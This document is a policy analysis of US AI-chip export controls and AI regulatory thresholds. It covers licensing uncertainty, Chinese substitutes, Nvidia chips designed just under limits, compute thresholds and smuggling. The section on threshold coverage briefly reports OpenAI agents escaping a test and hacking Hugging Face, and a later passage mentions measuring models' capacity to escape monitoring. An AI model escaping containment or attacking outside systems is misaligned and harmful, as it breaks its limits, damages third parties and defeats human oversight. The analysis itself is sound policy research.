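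A Malaysian company that began building a data centre in the summer of 2025 would have needed no licence to import its chips, because BIS had just said that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. If construction takes two years, the company will need a licence to fill the building with chips in the summer of 2027, but an American competitor next door won't. The Malaysian company could have known that BIS had promised to replace the rule, but not that Malaysia would be on the new list or that its competitor would be exempt.

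The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system, but it published no threshold for how many diverted chips would lead to either step. A company wanting to avoid the five countries therefore can't be sure its second choice will be safer, and may prefer to rent space from an American operator until it knows more.

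The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A company trying to anticipate the rule would have needed to follow officials at those two bodies rather than at BIS.

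## Do buyers build substitutes because permission is uncertain or because it is refused?

By July 2026 Chinese companies were supplying more than half of the AI chips sold in China. Refusal and state policy seem to explain most of this change, since the US refused outright to sell China its best chips and China's government was promoting domestic chips long before the controls. Opponents of case-by-case licensing can also blame unpredictable US decisions, but uncertainty better explains US allies' satellite purchases, because Washington rarely refused them anything.

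### Three explanations

Buyers who are uncertain about supply still prefer the foreign chip but fear losing access to it, while buyers who have been refused can't get it at all. Under the third explanation, industrial policy, the government wants a domestic chip industry whatever Washington decides. China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made domestic chips a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. The US first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022.

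The explanations predict different behaviour when controls loosen.

| Main cause | If controls loosen but may tighten again | If controls loosen for good |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain supply | Buyers order foreign chips but keep developing substitutes | Buyers gradually return |
| Refusal | Buyers order as many foreign chips as they can | Buyers return quickly |
| Industrial policy | The government discourages imports | The government still discourages imports |

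Under any of the three, some buyers will stay with a substitute they have already paid for, an effect known as hysteresis. The US has never loosened its controls in a way that looked permanent, so only the middle column can be tested against China's record.

### China's domestic AI chips

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* put deliveries by Chinese chipmakers at 1.65 million. The domestic share then passed 50%, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026). Around the end of September, Huawei's Eric Xu said that its Ascend chips alone were outselling Nvidia's in China. Huawei conceded that figures on Nvidia's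 share were hard to collect, according to *Глава Huawei* (2026), from the Russian site ServerNews.

A rising market share can exaggerate how fast the domestic industry is growing. Suppose Chinese companies sell 1.5 million chips in China and foreign companies sell 2 million, which gives the Chinese companies 43% of the market. If foreign sales fall to 1 million and Chinese sales stay the same, the Chinese share rises to 60%.

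Huawei nevertheless expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) also reported that Chinese factories could barely keep up with demand. Huawei's sales therefore depend heavily on how many chips it can make, which makes them weaker evidence of why customers want the chips.

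The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. On paper, the 2026 chips have the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's output for 2026 equals about 23 million H100s, so Huawei's is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

Many Ascend chips also contain foreign parts. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies make only in small quantities. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 2026 Ascends, a third of the total, rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Another 750,000 use a slower type that a Chinese company can probably supply. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

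The gap is narrower between the chips a Chinese company can choose from. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, and the H200 is similar to the H100 apart from its faster memory. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, while Chinese buyers reportedly agreed to pay about $27,000 for an H200. At those prices, the H200 offers nearly 50% more arithmetic per dollar. Nvidia's more mature software probably increases that advantage in practice.

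Chinese companies can switch to domestic chips more easily for running models than for training them, because Nvidia's lead matters most for training. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* judged the H200 far better for training than any other chip available in China. It cited a finding by researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek that Huawei's older Ascend 910C performed 60% as well as an H100. Li also reported that Nvidia still led in training frontier models.

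### What happened when American approval returned

Chinese companies tried to go back to Nvidia. They reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, which would have cost about $54 billion. They may have inflated their orders, but even a quarter of that sum would exceed the revenue Huawei expected from AI chips in 2026. If unreliable licensing had put these companies off American chips, they would hardly have placed such large orders.

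After President Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025, Beijing held them back. Chinese companies had to wait several months to order the chip, and could then order it only for specific institutions and uses, Tom's Hardware reported. By then Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic chips, according to the Associated Press. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, described H200 shipments stuck in "regulatory limbo" while Chinese firms ordered Huawei's 950PR.

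Huawei's forecast for the year averages $3 billion a quarter. Nvidia's sales in China came close to that, at $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, even though Beijing was limiting imports. This suggests that many buyers still preferred Nvidia's chips.

#### Why a government might block chips that its companies want

Suppose ten Chinese companies would each earn $20 million more with foreign chips than with domestic ones. If all ten bought domestic chips, the chipmaker would learn to make better ones, which would save China $500 million if Washington later cut off supply. Each company's order would contribute $50 million of that saving, but other companies would get most of the benefit, so each company prefers to import. The Chinese government compares a certain loss of $200 million with a possible saving of $500 million, and blocks imports if it sees more than a 40% chance of a cut-off.

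It would exempt a company that gains $60 million from using foreign chips, because that company's order adds at most $50 million to the saving. Beijing's decision to allow H200s only for some institutions and uses would fit this reasoning if it chose those with the most to lose from using domestic chips.

In this example, unpredictable licensing leads the government to push companies toward domestic chips, even though they would otherwise keep importing. The sudden H20 ban in April 2025 gave Beijing good reason to fear another cut-off. But suppose the government also values a domestic chip industry at $250 million for military reasons, even if foreign supply never stops. It would then block most imports however reliable Washington was. Beijing's restrictions fit either motive, so we can't infer from them how much American unpredictability contributed.

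Some of the chips on offer would have gone unsold even without Beijing's restrictions. A company that had already adapted its software to Ascend chips would have to pay to convert it back, and might have to pay again after the next ban.

### When sellers drop customers that nobody refused

Uncertainty can also affect buyers through their suppliers. An American exporter that isn't sure whether a sale is legal may turn it down, so the buyer needs a substitute even though no official has refused permission.

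In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) compared American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on its restricted lists with American companies of similar size, in the same industry, that exported to other Chinese customers. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after.

As the law required, the affected suppliers stopped selling restricted goods to the listed customers. But they also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS hadn't listed, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. The increase is from a low base, since these suppliers ended only about one such relationship every two years on average. The paper suggests that the suppliers feared further controls, or that other customers would pass their goods on to listed companies.

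The suppliers didn't replace the lost business with new customers in the United States or allied countries within three years. Their shares fell by an average of 2.5% after a listing, a combined loss of about $130 billion, and their revenues later fell by 8.6%.

The listed Chinese companies took on more Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Their existing suppliers outside the US also earned more. For example, Chinese companies bought more chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML until the Netherlands restricted those sales too.

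Most listed companies faced a presumption of denial, so their switch to Chinese suppliers is evidence about refusal. The unlisted customers that lost American suppliers would be better evidence about uncertainty, but Crosignani and colleagues didn't test whether those customers also turned to Chinese suppliers.

#### A vague rule from 2007

In June 2007 BIS began to require a licence for certain products if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. BIS had proposed to control 77 product categories but dropped 18 of them after public comments. To measure the rule's effect, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported products from the remaining 59 categories with companies that had imported only products from the dropped ones.

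| Outcome | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled products from the US | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled products from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Domestic suppliers' patent applications related to controlled products | +361% |

The last figure also reflects a low base, since applications rose from about two a year per hundred suppliers to about nine.

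Refused licences alone are unlikely to explain such a large fall in imports, because exporters could still sell to civilian users without a licence. But many exporters, especially smaller ones, couldn't tell which Chinese companies had military ties, so they avoided any sale that might break the law. The vague standard cut off many buyers almost as completely as a ban would have. Those buyers needed substitutes for products they could no longer get, so the study can't show how buyers behave when supply is uncertain but still available.

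BIS also considered how useful each product was to China's military and whether other countries sold it when choosing the 18 to drop, so the choice wasn't random. China's government may have been keener to develop the products that stayed on the list, and would then have encouraged more research into them anyway. Private companies accounted for most of the response, which is some evidence against this. When Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely by size, growth and past research, the increase in patents remained statistically significant, but the increase in research spending did not.

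The evidence for domestic suppliers is weaker. The study identified these suppliers from tax invoices for 2014, seven years after the rule. By then, companies that had developed a good replacement were more likely to be selling to the affected importers, which could make suppliers look more inventive than they were as a group.

### More patents, lower sales

Studies of the Entity List are evidence about refusal, because BIS reviews most applications to sell to listed companies with a presumption of denial. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses financial records from 2012 to 2024 to compare Chinese companies on the list with those that aren't. Listing reduced a company's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%, but didn't significantly change its solvency ratio, a sign of whether it is likely to survive.

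Albertson and colleagues also cite four studies that found listed companies did better on measures such as patent filings and R&D intensity. R&D intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue, so it can rise even if a company does no extra research. A company that spends $10 million of its $100 million revenue on research has an R&D intensity of 10%. If its revenue falls 58% and its research budget stays the same, its R&D intensity rises to 24%. Patent counts avoid this problem, but a patent doesn't show that a company can make the product in large numbers.

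### Communications satellites and munitions rules

American satellite exports are a better test of the effect of uncertainty, because officials refused very few applications. In 1996 the US government moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, to BIS's looser rules. Congress moved them back in March 1999, after a committee found that American satellite makers had given China information useful for missiles without a licence, some of it while the companies were investigating the crash of a Chinese rocket.

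The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) drew on a survey of 202 American space companies and business units. Officials refused only about 1% of their ITAR applications between 2003 and 2006. Yet the companies reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales because of licensing, mainly because it was slow. They needed a technical assistance agreement before they could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, and the average wait for one rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006.

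One company said that for large sales that Congress had to review, some foreign customers wouldn't sign a contract until Congress had approved the sale, but officials wouldn't send the case to Congress until the customer had signed.

The low refusal rate may understate how strict the rules were, because companies could avoid applying for licences they didn't expect to get. In the same survey, 16% of companies said they had decided not to apply in future. The lost sales figures are also the companies' own estimates, and the companies had an interest in looser rules.

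#### "ITAR-free" satellites

The law firm Milbank's *ITAR Reform* explains that a foreign product containing an ITAR-controlled part fell under ITAR itself. A European satellite with a single controlled American part could therefore need US permission before export. The French company Alcatel Space began marketing a satellite without such parts in 2002, and Thales Alenia Space later took over the business.

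European buyers also looked for substitutes for individual parts. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), American companies said the European Space Agency had directed European firms to find suppliers outside the US and had paid for the development of competing products. One European star tracker, an instrument that works out which way a spacecraft is pointing, was redesigned with French parts in place of American ones. In the same survey, 257 companies, or 22.5% of respondents, said US controls had encouraged foreign organisations to avoid American products or design them out.

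Complete ITAR-free satellites and replacement parts probably arose for different reasons. Hoffner (2020) argues in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* that China was the main market for ITAR-free satellites. According to The Space Review, Chinese operators bought no satellites subject to US export rules after the 1999 change. American rules kept competing satellites out of that market, so the complete ITAR-free satellite was mostly a response to refusal. Delay and uncertainty better explain why manufacturers replaced parts in satellites for European customers, who could usually get a licence eventually.

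#### How much market share did ITAR cost?

According to figures from the Air Force Research Laboratory, American companies' share of the satellite market fell after 1999, though the size of the fall depends on the measure.

| Period | Share of manufacturing revenue | Share of all commercial communications satellites launched | Share of those in geostationary orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1998 | 63% | 84% | 72% |
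| 1999–2001 | 52% | 79% | 66% |
| 2002–2006 | 42% | 65% | 62% |

The third column fell 19 points, partly because American companies had built large groups of small, low-orbit satellites in the late 1990s. The fall was only 10 points for geostationary satellites, which are larger and stay above one point on the equator.

Hoffner points out that the industry records revenue from a satellite when it is launched, often three years or more after the customer ordered it. Customers must therefore have ordered many of the satellites launched between 1999 and 2001 before Congress changed the rules. American companies lost 21 percentage points of revenue share, 11 of them in those years, so the rule change can't have caused the whole loss. The dot-com crash also pushed some American satellite operators into bankruptcy.

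American companies then recovered under the same ITAR rules, and their share of revenue reached 69% in 2013. By then Thales Alenia Space had dropped its ITAR-free range. The State Department also found that the range's most successful model, the Spacebus 4000, had always contained American parts for which some suppliers had failed to get licences. The US moved commercial satellites back to BIS's rules in November 2014 but kept the ban on sales to China.

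Hoffner accepts that the American share might have been even higher without ITAR. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated that the US lost $21 billion in satellite manufacturing revenue between 1999 and 2009, according to Breaking Defense. That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the annual loss companies reported in the 2007 survey, although the survey left out opportunities they never pursued. American companies probably lost sales because of ITAR, especially sales of parts, but the crash and the later recovery make it doubtful that ITAR caused most of the fall in market share.

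### Allied buyers and sovereign compute

Between 2003 and 2006, refusals involving allied countries came to no more than a third of 1% of all ITAR applications in the survey. If allies looked for substitutes anyway, refusal is unlikely to be the reason. The reason could be uncertainty, but it could also be protectionism. When the survey asked American companies what made foreign products competitive, the most common write-in answer was "Buy European" policies and protectionism.

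The same question arises over sovereign compute, meaning AI computing power that a country's own government or companies control. Some allied buyers cite unreliable access to American technology as a reason to build it. They have grounds for concern, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited chip sales to Poland, Switzerland and Israel, and in June 2026 US export restrictions interrupted access to two of Anthropic's models for 19 days. But a government that wants to subsidise its own technology companies can also use unreliable access to justify doing so, so its stated reasons are weak evidence of what it would do if access were secure.

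Sovereign compute can still run on American chips. Suppose uncertainty about American policy leads a Polish bank to stop renting computing power from an American cloud company and move its work to a Polish data centre full of Nvidia chips. Nvidia gains a sale even though the cloud company loses a customer. An American cloud company can no longer cut the bank off, but the data centre's owner still needs American permission to buy new chips.

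Buying chips designed in Europe would give the bank more protection, but not complete protection, because many of those chips would still fall under BIS's rules for foreign-made chips, much as European satellites with American parts fell under ITAR. An ally would have to replace the chip-design software and manufacturing equipment as well as the chip itself to be free of US controls. Few allies would find that worthwhile just to avoid occasional delays.

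### Stockpiles first, substitutes later

The H20's history comes closest to separating the effects of uncertainty from those of refusal in China. From early 2024 to April 2025, Chinese companies could buy the chip without a licence but had good reason to fear a ban. During that period they bought more American chips. In early 2025 they reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, more than twice Huawei's revenue from AI chips for the whole of that year.

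Domestic chips passed half of China's market only after Washington had stopped H20 sales and Beijing had begun to discourage imports. This order suggests that Washington's refusal and Beijing's policy did more than uncertainty to move purchases to Chinese suppliers. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect from uncertainty, since Huawei might have sold more chips in early 2025 if it could have made them.

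Sales figures also don't show early work on substitutes. A company that feared a ban in 2024 might have paid engineers to adapt its software to Huawei's Ascend chips while it was still buying H20s, then placed its first large Huawei order two years later. Companies that needed the more powerful chips Washington already refused to license would have had reason to do this work even if they didn't fear a ban on the H20. The clearest evidence on the effect of uncertainty would therefore be how much was spent on this work before April 2025 by companies that were satisfied with the H20.

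## Do firms comply in substance or design around the line?

Until April 2025, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H20 chip without a licence because Nvidia had designed it to stay just inside published American limits. This is the main evidence for critics of fixed rules, who argue that firms can design products to fall just short of a precise limit, and that these products may still do most of what officials wanted to prevent. Under discretion there is no published limit to design around, but applicants can still shape their products and paperwork to suit whoever decides.

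### From the A800 to the H20

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that both reached a speed of 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed of these links mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other.

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. For China, the company kept the chip's processing speed, slowed its link to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold it as the A800. A spokesperson said that the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022 and met the government's "clear test for reduced export control", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*. That was at about the time BIS published the rule. Officials had written to Nvidia about the A100 in August, and slowing a link doesn't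 take a new chip design. Nvidia later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800, and Intel did something similar with its Gaudi 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
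| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800, for China | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could choose which one to fail, and it chose the one that affected its customers less. If either condition had been enough, the H800 would have needed a licence for its processing speed alone.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed test and kept the 4,800 limit, so the rule now covered the A800 and H800. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The research firm SemiAnalysis explains that without the density limit, a buyer could have linked many chips that were each below the 4,800 limit into a machine far above it. An online account, *The Fab visualizations*, gives the density threshold as 5.92, combined with a TPP of 1,600. To stay below that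 density, a 4,000-TPP chip would have needed an area of at least 676 square millimetres, close to the largest chip a factory can print.

Exporters of chips in a band below these lines had to notify BIS 25 days before shipping. Nvidia designed three chips that avoided even the notification requirement. The table uses specifications from Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*.

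| Chip | TPP | Density | Nearest line | Distance below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Density of 3.2 | 2.2% |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |

Three chips within 4% of three different lines can't be a coincidence. SemiAnalysis described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

### Was it evasion?

Nvidia acted legally by selling chips that met the limit BIS had published. A limit of 2,400 allows a company to sell a chip rated at 2,368, so if officials didn't want that chip in China, they had set the limit too high.

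Whether Nvidia complied in substance depends on the chip. The H800 kept all of the H100's speed for AI arithmetic, so the first rule changed very little for customers that could work around slower links. The think tank Institute for Progress notes that H800s and H20s made up the vast majority of the chips used to train DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. But the H20 had 85% less processing speed than the H100, so for training, designing to the line gave the US government much of what it wanted. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimates that the controls implied a performance gap of 23.6 times, which policy changes proposed by January 2026 could shrink to 3.54 times. Replacing the H20 with the H200 would have almost exactly that effect.

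The H20 complied in substance for training models but hardly at all for running them. Memory bandwidth often matters more for running models, and the H20 had more of it than the H100. BIS hadn't limited bandwidth in these rules. That seems to be a fault in BIS's choice of measure rather than in its decision to publish it.

BIS already had the power to stop the H800 by sending Nvidia a letter. This weakens the argument for discretion that an official who saw the chip's specifications could have refused it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the line to enable AI work, she would control it the very next day. The H20 still stayed free of licensing for another sixteen months.

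The first correction took about a year, and the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months of it. The second took almost eighteen months, although Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg had relayed press reports that updates would come at least annually. Delays this long are enough to make a redesign profitable. If a redesign costs $50 million and earns $10 million a month, the company recovers its money in five months. On those figures, officials would have had to act less than five months after H800 sales began to make the chip unprofitable. The H20 lasted longer but ended with a $4.5 billion charge, so selling right up to a limit that officials already regret is also risky.

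### Training compute thresholds

Rules for AI models usually set the line by the number of computing operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. American rules mostly use 10^26, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53.

A developer can estimate the total before it starts. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about

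6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

operations, which is above the European line and below the American one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that it would be more direct to regulate a model's abilities. But developers often discover these only after training, when someone could already have stolen the model.

A known threshold encourages firms to cluster just below it, which is called bunching. French companies cluster at 49 employees because many labour rules begin at 50. Suppose training a model with more than 10^26 operations would cost a developer $30 million in audits and delay. The developer would stop just below the line if using 1.2 × 10^26 operations would earn it only $20 million more, but would cross it if using 2 × 10^26 would earn $100 million more. Researchers would then see unusually many models just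 under the line and a gap just above it that widens as regulation gets more expensive. This pattern is easy to see among thousands of French companies, but a few dozen frontier models would probably be too few to reveal it.

#### Most Claude models were below 10^26

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. *backslashN's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user backslashN (2026), cites a clarification that the count includes the later stages of training. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so most of the 2026 Claude models, which are far more capable, used less than five times as much.

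This looks like bunching, but better training methods can produce it without any avoidance. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations one year would take 10^26 the next and about 3.3 × 10^25 the year after. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations every year would never cross the line, yet its models would keep improving. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress.

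There are other reasons to doubt that Anthropic was avoiding the line. Kaplan wrote that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, whereas a firm dodging a limit would go as close to it as it could. Staying below the line would also have avoided little. BIS never enforced its 10^26 rule on model weights, and the duties under California's law fall mainly on the developer, which remains covered once it has trained a single model above the line. The word "most" allows for such a model, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models probably did use more than 10^26.

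If Congress required a licence above 10^26 FLOPs, though, developers now know they could stay below that threshold without giving up much. The disclosure also weakens an objection to a lower threshold. David Sacks said on 30 November that a proposed 10^25 threshold would burden smaller developers and was about 100 times below leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Most of the 2026 Claude models are actually less than ten times above it.

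#### Limiting something else

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A more efficient training method lowers the loss, so this measure would reflect progress that a count of operations does not. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code.

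Anthropic's figures show how much a measure of loss leaves out. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data, and Anthropic ran the tests behind its index under varying settings, so small differences mean little. Still, a developer facing a cap on loss could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining alone could push developers towards reinforcement learning and create new safety risks. As with the H800, the firm would hold back on the quantity that officials measure and make up for it elsewhere.

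### What makes a good threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises choosing a threshold that matches the purpose of the law, then checking when a firm will know where its model falls on that measure, whether experts agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can verify the result. The timing matters because a firm can't prepare for duties it discovers after release. The table applies these tests to the four kinds of threshold the report describes.

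| Threshold based on | When the developer knows | Ease of measurement | Can outsiders check? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the company | Before training | Easy | Usually | Small developers of powerful models, such as DeepSeek |
| Training compute | Before training | Fairly easy | Perhaps, through data centre operators | Efficient models |
| Results on risk tests | After training | Disputed | Yes, by repeating the tests | Abilities that the tests don't draw out |
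| Number of users | After release | Hard for models anyone can download | Partly | Dangerous models with few users |

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that officials should use training compute only as a first filter, to find models that deserve a closer look. Besides the efficiency problem, training compute doesn't show how widely people will use a model. It is also hard to count when one model learns from another's output, and it leaves out the growing amount of computing models do when answering questions.

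Training compute is also harder for outsiders to check than the table may suggest. Nesov had guessed that some of Anthropic's Opus models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks they took less than 10^26. Checking is hard partly because chips can do roughly twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so someone who knows only how many chips ran and for how long can be wrong by a factor of two. TPP corrects for this by multiplying by the numbers' bit length, but the training thresholds don't.

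Verification matters because firms may decide that a rule doesn't apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study by Wright and colleagues of a New York City law requiring audits of software used in hiring. Employers judged for themselves whether the law covered them, and only 18 of the 391 studied had posted an audit. Outsiders couldn't tell which of the rest were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", and it costs a firm much less than redesigning a product.

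A rule can also fail to cover the events people care about most. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That request doesn't fit a firm content to do only what the law requires, but a company in that position may expect tougher rules whatever it does and prefer to help write them.

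### What applicants do under discretion

Firms still design products for the regulator when there is no fixed line. Nvidia developed the B30A, a version of its Blackwell chip for China, without any published limit that would have allowed it, so it had to guess what officials would accept. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that President Trump declined to let the company sell the chip there.

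Discretion can make cautious firms do more than the law requires. Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers dropped Chinese customers that BIS had never listed, which they would have little reason to do under a rule that named every prohibited customer. Whether this is better compliance depends on how many of those customers were harmless.

Other firms will put their effort into persuasion. Suppose a licence is worth $50 million to an exporter. Screening its customers properly costs $5 million and raises its chance of approval by 10 percentage points, which is worth $5 million on average, so the exporter only breaks even. Lobbyists cost $1 million and raise the chance by 5 points, which is worth $2.5 million, so the exporter hires them for an average net gain of $1.5 million. Officials could change that by giving more weight to screening, but only if they can tell whether a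 firm screens well or just describes its screening well.

Nvidia announced in July 2025 that the US government had promised it H20 licences, a few days after Jensen Huang met President Trump. The timing doesn't prove that the meeting changed the decision, since the US was also negotiating with China. Firms also lobby over fixed rules, but they do it while the rules are being drafted. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's legislature weakened SB 53 after pressure from the technology industry.

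Applicants also rate their own risk of diversion. Every H200 application in the House records rated it as low, including those that named two suspected front companies. An honest exporter and a dishonest one will both write "low" if nobody checks, so officials learn nothing from the answer. Under fixed rules, buyers also report on themselves when they certify that they are within their yearly limit. An auditor can later check the number of chips against shipping records, but would struggle to show that a "low" rating was a lie.

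### Smuggling

Redesigning a chip is legal and visible. Officials could read the H20's specifications and count Nvidia's sales. Smuggling is illegal and hidden, so the cases that reach court give only a lower limit on how much occurs.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, mostly to China. At the H200's reported price of $27,000, that would be about 6,000 chips. In the largest known case, the Institute for Progress reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a processor's circuits, in violation of US controls. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so it could make about a million processors with them, more than all the Ascends that Epoch AI thinks it made in 2025. US officials were considering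 a $1 billion fine for TSMC, which had made the dies.

Established companies have broken the rules too. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over about $45 million of sales to a Chinese military university. Software costs little to copy, so most of the revenue was probably profit. A seller who thought the chance of getting caught was less than one in three could therefore have expected to make money. This calculation leaves out prison and lost reputation, which may deter people more than the fine does.

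None of these cases is strong evidence for or against published criteria. The buyers faced near-certain refusal, and they would have had the same reason to smuggle if officials had refused them case by case. Smuggling depends on how strict the controls are and how likely detection is. Rules can reduce smuggling, because a company allowed to buy H20s has less need of smuggled H100s. But by the same logic, a case-by-case regime that approves many H200s reduces it even more.

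### Repairs

#### Scheduled reviews

A fixed date for reviewing each threshold would limit how long a mistake can last. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, a threshold can fall out of date by a factor of at most three with annual reviews, and nine with reviews every two years. Firms would know when the threshold might change, but buyers would also have a reason to stockpile before that date and investors a reason to pause.

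Officials must also decide whether to raise or lower compute thresholds over time. Belfield expected them to rise, so that they would cover only the few largest models. That makes sense if the aim is to spare small developers, but a threshold meant to catch a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The July text of the FRONTIER Act allows officials only to raise the threshold.

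#### Several measures at once

Firms find it harder to design around a rule that applies when any one of several measures is too high. The January 2026 rule for H200-class chips, for example, limits both TPP and memory bandwidth. For models, the EU lets its regulator consider evidence besides the 10^25 FLOP threshold, including test results and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a model below the threshold. These provisions make the threshold harder to design around, but developers of models below it can no longer be sure they are exempt.

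Anthropic proposes combining measures of a finished model's abilities, its capacity to escape monitoring, and the share of the work of building new models that AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic's own risk teams. These measures reflect the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but they are harder to turn into a formula that developers can apply on their own.

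Careful drafting can make a rule harder to design around. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define work that makes AI more capable so that companies can't avoid the definition by relabelling what they do. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. A company would then have to show that a project belongs in an exempt category, and would gain nothing by renaming it.

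#### Audits after approval

Audits can improve both fixed rules and case-by-case licensing because they check what a firm did rather than what it promised. Suppose an exporter would make $10 million from a sale to a buyer it suspects. If auditors check one sale in twenty, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to deter the sale. If they check one in four, the threshold falls to $40 million. Audits happen after shipment, so they don't hold up honest exporters, whereas a longer review before approval delays everyone.

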